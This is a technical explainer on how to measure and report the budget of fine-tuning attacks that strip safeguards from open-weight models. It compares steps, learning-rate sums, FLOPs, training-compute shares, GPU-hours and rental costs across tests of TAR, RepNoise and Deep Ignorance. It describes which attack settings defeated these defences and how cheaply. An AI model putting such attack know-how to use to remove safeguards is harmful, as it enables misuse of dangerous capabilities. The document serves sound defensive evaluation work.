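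The sum is only a rough guide even with Adam. Steps in opposite directions cancel out. If the direction for some weight were random at each step, 1,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would typically move it by about 0.0006 instead of 0.02. Small batches have noisier gradients, so more of their movement cancels out. A sudden large gradient, with common settings (0.9 for the average in m and 0.999 for the one in v), can instead move a weight by about three times the learning rate in one step.

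Sums for full-parameter training and LoRA are not comparable either, because LoRA applies the learning rate to two small matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to the model. Qi and colleagues repeated two attacks on TAR, one using full-parameter training and the other LoRA. Both had the same data, steps, batch size and constant learning rate, and so the same sum. The LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard, as TAR's developers had reported, while the original full-parameter test had restored only part of the knowledge.

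Changing the weights too much can damage the model's general ability instead of removing the safeguard. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers, without regard to usefulness, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

### The narrow range of tested rates

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that experiments on how fine-tuning affects safety are usually run once, with fixed settings, because of their cost, and that the learning rate and optimiser have received little attention. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk partly because they used low learning rates. In its own experiments, the higher rate also gave better accuracy on most of the tasks the models were trained on. A developer therefore can't dismiss high rates on the assumption that they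 would ruin the model.

Batch size, learning rate and schedule affect the durability claim for RepNoise, a defence that turns activations on harmful text into noise. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's main tests used learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, so the highest was less than three times the lowest. RepNoise's developers acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence. The claim of 10,000 examples therefore holds, at best, for attacks with a limited learning rate. Quoting only the number of examples makes the claim much broader than the tests support.

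The RepNoise tests also show how much a comparison between attacks can depend on the unit. With batches of 4, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps. The learning rate rises from zero to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and falls back to zero, so it averages about half the peak and adds up to about 0.1 over all the steps. One of the attacks on TAR took 1,000 steps with batches of 64 at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 64,000 examples and a sum of 0.02. The attack on RepNoise therefore had 2.5 times as many steps and five times the summed learning rate, but less than a sixth as many examples. None of these ratios shows which defence was stronger, because the two attacks targeted different models and different kinds of safeguard.

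### Repeating an attack with another seed or trainer

The outcome can vary even when every listed setting is held constant. Qi and colleagues showed this in a paper (preprint December 2024, ICLR 2025). They used the defended models and attack code that the RepNoise and TAR developers had released, and ran only the kinds of attack those developers claimed their defenses could resist.

Qi and colleagues first varied the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code did not shuffle the data and always picked the model's most likely answer, so repeating a test gave the same result. The TAR code was meant to shuffle the data, but a software library it used could undo the shuffling or replace the chosen seed. Qi and colleagues corrected this and ran each attack five times.

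A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three full-parameter attacks of 1,000 steps, fewer than the 5,000 its developers had originally claimed it could withstand. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had raised accuracy on WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. The undefended model scores about 71%.

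The original results were within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not misreported anything. They had seen one draw from a wide distribution. The claim still fails at 1,000 steps, because reordering the same data doesn't make it a different kind of attack. However, anyone who runs the attack five times uses five times the stated budget.

RepNoise gave a similar result. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an attack on the undefended model. The runs used the same learning rates and number of examples as the original tests.

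Qi and colleagues then replaced the training program written by RepNoise's developers with a standard one from Hugging Face, keeping the same model, data and settings. The attacks became more consistent, and the protected model ended up as vulnerable as the unprotected one. The two programs differed in details such as which tokens counted towards the loss. Attacks on TAR were also generally more stable and successful with the standard program.

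A weak or faulty training program makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, and readers can't detect this from the stated budget. Results also vary with the random seed, but this matters less if the developer reports the worst of several runs, as Qi and colleagues recommend. If the developer reports only one run, a figure such as "1,000 steps" applies to a single ordering of the data.

### A different schedule with the same budget

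Qi and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule of one of the attacks on TAR, keeping the data, batch size, number of steps and peak rate the same. The rate originally rose quickly to its peak and stayed there, but in their version it rises more gradually and then falls to zero along a cosine curve.

The two sums are easy to compute. The original schedule is at its peak for nearly the whole run, and its 1,000 learning rates add up to about 985 times the peak. In the new schedule, the straight rise from zero averages half the peak, and so does the cosine fall back to zero. The total is therefore 500 times the peak. With a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the comparison is as follows:

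| | Original schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps × batch size | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Estimated FLOPs | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sum of learning rates | 0.0197 | 0.0100 |
| Outcome | varied widely, sometimes failed | consistently restored most of the knowledge |

The new attack could move the weights only about half as far as the other, but it was more reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection depends on instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which barely affect a total taken over 1,000 steps. The effect may well be smaller for other safeguards, particularly for models that never learned the restricted material.

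Still, one such case is enough to show that attacks with the same budget can differ in success. The two attacks use the same numbers of steps, examples, tokens and FLOPs, so no unit of training volume distinguishes them. Their summed learning rates differ, but the more successful attack has the lower sum, so it would look weaker by that measure.

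## Computing FLOPs and the share of original training compute

The number of tokens in an attack does not show how much arithmetic the attacker's chips had to do, because that also depends on the size of the model. A million tokens take about ten times as many operations on a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) as on one with 7 billion. A budget in FLOPs includes this difference, and a reader can usually estimate it from two numbers:

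training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. O'Brien and colleagues take the formula from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The European Commission also accepts it as an approximation for some dense large language models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

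### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the computation in a language model is multiplication by weight matrices. In a layer with input x, weight matrix W and output y = Wx, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

The training software then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight affected the loss. At each layer it starts from g(y), the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and computes two more slopes:

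g(x) = Wᵀ · g(y)

g(W) = g(y) · xᵀ

The activation gradient carries the error signal down to the layer below, and the optimiser uses the weight gradient to update the layer's weights. Computing each gradient takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, as the forward pass does, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOPs per parameter per token and the two passes together take 6. The optimiser's update takes a few more operations per parameter, but only once per step, so it adds little to the total when a step covers thousands of tokens.

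LoRA freezes W, so the software can skip g(W). It still needs g(x), because the error signal can reach the small trainable matrices in the lower layers only by passing through the frozen weights above them. The cost is therefore

LoRA FLOPs ≈ (4N + 6M) × D

where M is the number of parameters in the LoRA matrices. In September 2025, John Schulman worked through this count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company. For a square matrix with n rows and a LoRA addition of rank r (the number of columns in B), he counts 3n² multiply-adds per token for full fine-tuning and 2n² + 6nr for LoRA. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 50.3 million against 33.9 million, or 67.4%.

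Most other recent counts agree. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) counts two large matrix products per layer for LoRA and three for full fine-tuning. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, treats LoRA's backward pass as using the same compute as the forward pass, which also gives about 4N.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) counts only the forward pass through the frozen weights plus three times the forward FLOPs of the LoRA matrices, which totals little more than 2N FLOPs per token. This omits the activation gradients, most of which an attacker could avoid computing only by confining LoRA to the last few layers. A paper that includes them could therefore report twice the LoRA budget for an identical run.

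LoRA can also take more steps than full fine-tuning while using fewer FLOPs. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on increasingly long reasoning problems. To reach the same level as full fine-tuning, LoRA with rank 8 needed 1.56 times as many steps but 0.95 times the compute. With rank 64, it needed 1.13 times the steps and 0.85 times the compute. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ratios are approximate, but a safeguard that withstands somewhat more steps of LoRA than of full fine-tuning does not necessarily force the attacker to use more compute.

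### Long contexts, mixtures of experts and recomputation

The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on the tokens before it. This part has no weights of its own, and its cost per token grows with the length of the text. If each token can attend only to earlier ones, it adds about

6 × layers × width × context length

Attention adds training FLOPs per token in proportion to the model's number of layers, its context length and its width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. At their context length of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 4% to a FLOP estimate that leaves it out, which is little enough to ignore. In a model of the same shape with a context of 52,000 tokens, attention would double the estimate.

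LoRA reduces compute by a smaller share in long contexts, because freezing weights doesn't reduce the FLOPs used to compute attention between tokens. With a context of 52,000 tokens, LoRA would need about five-sixths of the FLOPs of full fine-tuning, compared with two-thirds in short contexts.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so N should be the number of parameters active for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in Thinking Machines' experiments, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. Using the total would overstate the FLOPs about tenfold. The attacker still needs enough memory to hold all 30 billion parameters.

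A run may also perform more operations than the formula predicts. Training software normally keeps the results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, it can discard most of them and recompute them when needed, which is called activation checkpointing. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the total rises from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token. For LoRA, the total rises from about 4 to about 6, the same as full fine-tuning without checkpointing.

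O'Brien and colleagues put the compute for their pretraining runs at 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token, and attribute most of the excess over the usual 6 to checkpointing. Attention could account for much of the remaining 0.32. Their explanation of the formula mistakenly gives 2 FLOPs per parameter for the backward pass, the same as for the forward pass. The backward pass should have 4, which brings the total to 6.

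### One attack compared with pretraining

The main fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* processed 305 million tokens on a model with 6.86 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning therefore took

6 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 305 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

and LoRA about 0.8 × 10¹⁹. Counting every token slot, including any padding, also gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹ after rounding, so the uncertainty about padding does not affect this conversion.

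The team originally trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs by the same formula. The full fine-tuning attack used about 0.055% of that, and the LoRA attack about 0.037%. The attack's share is much larger when measured in steps, because each original step processed far more text than an attack step. Its 10,000 steps are 7.6% of the 131,130 in the original training.

Both figures in such a comparison need to be counted the same way. The original training took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs if checkpointing is counted. Dividing the attack's 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by this larger number lowers the share to 0.04%, although neither run has changed.

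FLOPs can also be used to compare the attacker's compute with the developer's. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filtering pipeline took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute for training one model. That is about 20 times the compute of one full fine-tuning attack, but the developer filters the text only once and can reuse it for other models.

### Share of original training compute as a budget

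The share of original training compute compares the attack with what the attacker saves by starting from someone else's model. Its natural upper limit is 100%, because an attacker with that much compute, and the data and skill to use it, could train a similar model without the safeguard. Resisting larger attacks would therefore add no protection. The limit may be lower in practice, because better training methods can let later developers reach the same ability with less compute.

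Published tests are far from that limit. In an online exchange about RepNoise, a commenter objected that one pass over 10,000 examples is a tiny attack compared with pretraining. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the attack would process 10 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the 2 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 2.

The commenter proposed that a defence should withstand at least $1 million of spending, and perhaps much more, by an open-source community that wants to unlock a model. For a country such as China or a large terrorist group, the commenter put the budget closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training from scratch, and saw no promising way to withstand such an attacker. One of RepNoise's developers agreed that the paper's attacks were "baby" sized and that such defences would not stop a group able to train its own model. The developer still thought it worthwhile to aim for resistance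 at every budget below that.

For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 1% to 10% of the original compute would mean fine-tuning on 5.5 to 55 billion tokens, which is 18 to 180 times as many as in the paper's longest attack. The paper's result is evidence about attackers with modest resources, and its tests do not show what would happen at these larger budgets.

The two proposed budgets aren't interchangeable. A $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, so an attacker with $1 million could have paid for it twice. For a model that cost $100 million to train, $1 million would be 1% of the training cost.

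The share is an attractive unit for comparing models of different sizes because parameters cancel out. If an attacker uses full fine-tuning, and both estimates use the same formula, then

share = (6 × N × D_attack) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_attack / D_original

The share has a weakness as a measure because it depends on how much text the developer originally used. Developers often train small models on far more text than their size would call for, because small models are cheaper to run. The table applies an attack of 305 million tokens to a *Deep Ignorance* model and to three unnamed models that the European Commission describes in its guidelines.

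| Model | Parameters | Original training tokens | FLOPs of attack | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.86 billion | 0.55 trillion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.055% |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.009% |
| Model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0017% |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0008% |

From the first row to the last, the FLOPs fall about 11-fold and the share falls about 65-fold, though the amount of fine-tuning text is the same. An attack on Model C looks trivial as a share of original training compute mainly because its developer trained it for so long.

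The same effect distorts comparisons between published tests. The largest attacks by TAR's developers used at most 16.4 million token slots, a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. But they attacked Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Stating both budgets as shares of original training compute widens the gap from 20-fold to more than 500-fold. The larger ratio is misleading because nothing suggests that Llama 3's longer pretraining makes its safeguards proportionally harder to remove.

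The same share of original training compute is far more FLOPs for a frontier model than for a small one. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, 0.055% is 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 440 times the compute of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. A developer who reports only the share doesn't tell readers whether an attacker would need a few chips or a large cluster. Readers also can't calculate the share if the developer keeps the original compute secret. A budget in FLOPs avoids both problems, and readers who know the original compute can still calculate the share.

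### The European Commission's one-third threshold

EU regulators also use a share of training compute to help decide whether a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the AI Act, providers have duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. The indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

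If the company does not know the original compute and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed number instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they set out the interpretation on which the Commission bases enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, as the guidelines had announced and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

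The Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute was not designed to measure durability. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, it would be 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 600 times the compute used in the longest attack. Łucki and colleagues nearly undid the RMU unlearning method with 15 steps. An attacker could therefore remove a safeguard completely with far less compute than the Commission expects a significant change in the model to take. Developers shouldn't present resistance up to some fraction of this threshold as a step towards a legal safety standard.

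The Commission uses a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This is a good reason to adjust for the number of parameters, which a token count already does, but a weaker reason to divide by the amount of original training text as well, as the share of original training compute does.

The guidelines are more useful as a model for counting compute. Under them, a developer should estimate compute to within 30% and record the assumptions behind the estimate. The count excludes operations repeated for activation checkpointing, so the right factor is 6 FLOPs per parameter per token even where the chips perform 8. It also excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Applying that exclusion to an attacker would leave out much of the compute they use.

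The guidelines recommend the formula only for models that are large relative to the length of their input, which they test by comparing the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with 6.86 billion parameters would pass this test with an input of 50 billion tokens. The test seems to have been meant to use the model's width instead, which would set the limit for that model at around 49,000 tokens.

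### Reinforcement learning

Some tampering, including the kinds tested in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, involves no training, so its step count is zero. In reinforcement learning, a single step can take a lot of computation. The model generates several answers to each of a set of questions, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

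Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOPs per active parameter. Training on the token afterwards takes another 6. A step with q questions, k answers per question and an average of L tokens per answer therefore needs at least

8 × N × q × k × L FLOPs

if the model trains once on each answer. Prompts, scoring by another model and text from tools such as a web browser add to this. LoRA lowers the factor from 8 to about 6, a saving of a quarter instead of a third, because generation costs as much as before.

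According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. This ordinary training run had almost the same number of steps as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but it processed 5.3 million answers, while the attack processed 160,000 examples. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, each step would have generated 2.6 million tokens. On models of equal size, such a step would take about 100 times as many FLOPs as a step of the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

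How much a model learns is not proportional to the compute used. Schulman argues that common reinforcement-learning methods give the model roughly one bit per answer, since a whole answer receives a single score. In supervised training, the model can learn from every token, and he roughly estimates up to one bit per token for language-model datasets. By these estimates, the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied about 5 million bits, while the roughly 152 million unique tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack could have supplied up to 150 million. Both are upper bounds, and some reinforcement-learning methods may extract more. The estimates still suggest that equal FLOP budgets for the two kinds of training test a safeguard in different ways, particularly when the attacker has to supply missing knowledge.

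In the best-known reinforcement-learning attack on an open-weight model, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger version of its own gpt-oss could become before releasing it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers trained a near-final copy to comply with harmful requests, which reduced refusal rates on unsafe prompts to near zero. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Across their internal tests, the resulting models were generally less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

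Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a compute budget of, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. This is close to a developer stating how much fine-tuning compute it assumes an attacker has, and the attacker's inability to train a comparable model implies that the budget is less than 100% of the original training compute. But seven figures can mean anything from $1 million to nearly $10 million, and the figure describes the assumed attacker, so OpenAI may have spent a different amount on its own runs.

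OpenAI's paper does not give the number of steps, the batch size or the number of tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues could not include the study in their comparison of attacks, although they describe its fine-tuning as extensive. OpenAI's team shared only high-level details to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the data and training settings, but a weaker one to withhold the total FLOPs, which would reveal little about the method and would let readers compare the test with others.

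The study also differs from a usual durability claim because the refusal safeguard failed, and OpenAI based its case for release on how capable the model was after the attack. A larger attack is stronger evidence for that case because it leaves a real attacker less room to do better. The size of the attack therefore matters as much as it does in a claim that a safeguard held, but readers have only an approximate dollar allowance for it.

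## Turning compute into GPU-hours, dollars and elapsed time

Three formulas turn a FLOP count into machine time, money and waiting time:

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

elapsed hours = GPU-hours ÷ number of GPUs

Peak speed is the most FLOPs a chip can perform per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed a run achieves. The last formula holds only if the work divides perfectly among the GPUs.

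In 2023 and 2024, some papers reported how many dollars and minutes it took to remove a model's safeguards. Recent papers more often give the number of steps and examples. O'Brien and colleagues also report their hardware and hours.

### Peak speed and utilisation

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran on NVIDIA's H200. NVIDIA (2023) lists the chip's peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, as 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second. A footnote marks this figure "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the rated speed when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet that condition, so the right figure is the dense peak, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives as 989 trillion. Using the larger number would underestimate the GPU-hours by half. NVIDIA rates a slower version of the chip, the H200 NVL, at 1,671 trillion with sparsity, or about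 836 trillion without.

Real runs stay well below the peak. Chips sit idle while data arrives from their own memory or from other chips, and while the software saves or tests the model. When O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on H100s, which have the same dense peak as the H200, each chip averaged 558 trillion FLOPs per second, or 56% of the peak. Even a benchmark that only multiplies matrices reaches about 794.5 trillion on an H100, according to an engineering handbook they cite. That is about 80% of the peak, so an estimate that assumes higher utilisation is almost certainly wrong.

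The 56% includes the operations that the chips repeated for activation checkpointing. Utilisation was 41% if only the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token are counted. Either percentage gives the reported 15,632 GPU-hours for one model if the FLOPs are counted the same way. Combining 6 FLOPs per parameter per token with 56% utilisation gives about 11,300 GPU-hours, which is more than a quarter too low.

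### How long the *Deep Ignorance* attacks took

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. It is unclear whether this covers one run or all four runs on a model, two of which used LoRA, though one run is the more natural reading. Each reading can be checked by comparing the FLOP estimates with the 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs that 34 GPU-hours would supply at the H200's dense peak.

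| What took 17 hours | FLOPs | Implied utilisation | GPU-hours for all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-parameter run | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10% | 136 |
| One LoRA run | 0.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7% | 136 |
| All four runs together | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 35% | 34 |

If the chips were the NVL version, the 10% becomes 12% and the 35% becomes 41%.

Both readings are plausible. A utilisation of 35% is close to what the same team achieved in pretraining, which suggests that all four runs fitted into the 17 hours. But pretraining code is carefully tuned because each run costs so much, and an unoptimised fine-tuning script that often pauses to test the model could easily run at 10%. Because the 17 hours could refer to each run or to all four together, the total cost of the attacks is uncertain by a factor of four, even if the number of steps and tokens is known exactly.

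Readers face a similar uncertainty when a paper doesn't report GPU-hours. At 100% utilisation, one full-parameter run would take 3.5 GPU-hours, the minimum for this chip and number format. It would take about 9 at 40% utilisation and about 35 at 10%. If a paper reports measured GPU-hours for each run, readers don't have to guess, and they can still calculate the utilisation.

### Rental prices in late 2026

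Cloud companies rent out GPUs under several kinds of contract. On-demand customers pay for the time they use and can stop whenever they like. Spot or preemptible machines are cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice, so a run has to save its progress often. Customers can also get a lower price by paying in advance or committing for years.

Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives a small cloud company's rates, and Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* gives the rates of a larger company that specialises in AI. Among the general-purpose clouds, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists prices for prepaid H200s, and Google Cloud's *加速器优化型定价* lists on-demand and spot prices for a machine with eight H200s. The table applies these rates to both possible totals for the *Deep Ignorance* attacks.

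| Provider and contract | Dollars per H200-hour | 34 GPU-hours | 136 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, preemptible | from 0.79 | from $27 | from $107 |
| Jarvislabs, spot | 2.29 | $78 | $311 |
| Jarvislabs, on demand | 4.59 | $156 | $624 |
| Google Cloud, spot | 5.28 | $179 | $718 |
| Nebius, on demand | 5.40 | $184 | $734 |
| AWS, prepaid | 5.97 to 6.87 | $203 to $233 | $812 to $934 |
| Google Cloud, on demand | 10.60 | $360 | $1,442 |

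The highest on-demand price is 2.3 times the lowest, and the highest price overall is 13 times the lowest. Because the hours are also uncertain by a factor of four, the four attacks on one model could have cost from $27 to $1,442. The $27 figure is not a safe basis for a budget because Nebius can change its spot price as often as every 15 minutes.

The rates are from slightly different dates. Jarvislabs' are from October 2026. Nebius' and Google's lists are undated, but Nebius' H100 price of $4.50 took effect on 1 October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the consultancy updated this autumn. The AWS prices are from before an update in October, when the prepaid H100 rate was 15% above its August level, so AWS may now charge more for H200s as well.

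The hourly rate can also understate the bill, because some providers sell only in bulk. Google's H200 machine has eight GPUs, so running the two-GPU setup on it for 17 hours means paying for 136 GPU-hours and using 34. AWS also sells prepaid H200s in groups of eight, and ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports a minimum of one day. The smallest purchase at the table's lower rate is therefore $1,146, over five times the $203 that the formula gives. Jarvislabs rents single H200s and charges by the second, so the formula works well there.

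Customers do not always pay the list price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices for the same chip can also differ within one company. Runpod charges $4.39 an hour for an H100 in its "Secure Cloud" and from $2.69 in its "Community Cloud".

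### What a dollar figure must specify

A dollar figure changes with the rental market even if the attack and the safeguard stay the same. In October 2025, an H200 cost $3.50 an hour at Nebius (2025), so 34 GPU-hours cost $119. At the company's current rate of $5.40 an hour, the same 34 GPU-hours cost $184.

GPU rental prices rise and fall. In June 2025, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% for on-demand H100 machines and up to 26% for one type of H200 machine. In January 2026, AWS raised the prepaid price of another eight-H200 machine from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. That price had reached $47.76 before the October update. Prices of different chips can also move in opposite directions within days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports those changes for NVIDIA's B200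 and the newer B300 in the week to 28 November.

This matters most for large budgets set in dollars from the start, such as the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker in the gpt-oss study. At Nebius' on-demand rates, $1 million bought about 286,000 H200-hours in October 2025 and buys about 185,000 now. A developer who repeated the dollar claim at current prices would be claiming resistance to 35% less computation.

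A GPU-hour figure also needs a hardware type, because some chips do more work in an hour than others. The older A100 has a dense BF16 peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, about a third of the H200's. At equal utilisation, work that takes 34 hours on an H200 takes about 108 on an A100. AWS's prepaid price for the A100 was as low as $1.475 an hour, which makes the total $159, about a fifth less than the $203 on the H200.

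Memory affects both speed and the choice of chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. An attack that fits in 80 gigabytes and doesn't depend much on memory speed should take about equally long on either chip. Jarvislabs charges $3.49 an hour for the H100 and $4.59 for the H200, so the same 34 GPU-hours would cost $119 on the H100 and $156 on the H200.

A published price index could make a dollar estimate depend less on the choice of provider. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for renting an H100, A100 or B200, which combine prices from many sellers. A developer could multiply the GPU-hours by the index on a stated day. The indexes do not cover the H200, so the developer would first need to convert the *Deep Ignorance* attacks to H100-hours.

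### Owned and idle hardware

An attacker who already has GPUs pays no rent, so several prices per GPU-hour are defensible. Jarvislabs puts the market price of a server with eight H200s at $350,000 to $420,000. If the owner keeps all eight busy for three years, the purchase price comes to about $1.66 to $2.00 per GPU-hour, and 34 GPU-hours cost $57 to $68. If the server is in use only a tenth of the time, these costs are ten times higher.

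For someone with access to a server that would otherwise stand idle, perhaps at a university or an employer, the only added cost is electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 34 GPU-hours use at most about 24 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the server. That electricity costs a few dollars at ordinary prices. The server's owner also forgoes whatever they could earn by renting it out, but an attacker who isn't the owner doesn't bear that cost.

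These figures are all valid, but some measure the full cost of a facility and others measure the extra cost of one more job. The market rental price is more useful for a durability claim because other people can check it, as long as the developer does not present it as the least an attacker could spend. The rental price also excludes wages and preparation, which can cost more than the rental itself in a small attack.

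### Fine-tuning services that charge per token

Some companies fine-tune a model on a customer's data and charge by the token. Researchers used such a service in the Alpaca experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI does not publish. The cost is then

dollars = (tokens processed ÷ 1,000,000) × price per million tokens

The customer no longer needs to know the chip's speed or utilisation, because the company bears the cost of any idle time. Services usually charge for every pass through the data, so the price depends on the total tokens processed, not the number of unique tokens.

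Dividing the rental cost by the number of tokens makes it comparable with such a price. Each *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens. At Jarvislabs' on-demand rate, 34 GPU-hours cost $156, or $0.51 per million tokens if one run took all 34 and $0.13 if the four runs shared them. A hypothetical service charging $0.30 per million would be cheaper than renting in the first case and more than twice as expensive in the second.

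Per-token prices from hosted services are easy to calculate but make poor general budgets for open-weight models. A service offers only certain models and settings, and the company running it can inspect the training data and refuse the job. An attacker who rents chips doesn't face those limits on settings. A developer who bases a dollar figure on a hosted service should therefore name the service and say whether it allows the tested attack.

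### Why elapsed time says little about the attacker's effort

Elapsed time is the least portable of these units because it depends on how many GPUs the attacker uses at once. With perfect scaling, 34 GPU-hours take 17 hours on two GPUs, just over four hours on eight, and about two hours on 16, all for the same rental cost.

Elapsed time can make an attack look too large relative to the models' original training, which took about five days per model on 128 H100s. If one attack took 17 hours, it lasted 14% as long as the original training but used only 0.2% of the GPU-hours and 0.055% of the FLOPs. An attack step took about 6 seconds and a pretraining step about 3.4 seconds, even though the pretraining step processed 128 times as much text.

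More GPUs speed up an attack only to a point. Each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so GPUs can share the work only within a step. The usual method is to split the batch's examples among the GPUs, so a batch of 16 can keep at most 16 GPUs busy. The pretraining batches held 2,048 examples of the same length, enough to give each of the 128 GPUs 16 examples. An attacker could use more GPUs by making the batches larger, but that changes the number of steps and examples the attack needs.

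Scaling becomes less efficient before it reaches that limit. Suppose eight H200s share a full-parameter step of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. At 40% utilisation, each would need about 0.4 seconds to process its two examples. The chips must then average their gradients, which occupy about 13.7 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. In a common procedure, each chip sends about 24 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.05 seconds over the links inside the server. These links connect only eight chips. With 16, each chip does half as much arithmetic but sends slightly more data, some of which must cross the slower network between servers. LoRA loses less efficiency because its gradients are far smaller.

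Getting the chips can take longer than the run. Jarvislabs says it can start a machine in about 90 seconds. AWS customers can reserve prepaid machines up to eight weeks in advance, and the company has largely sold out of large committed capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS keeps some capacity for on-demand customers, but users reported difficulty getting even ordinary machines. A shortage could delay an attacker who has no other supplier, but the delay would not measure the safeguard's strength.

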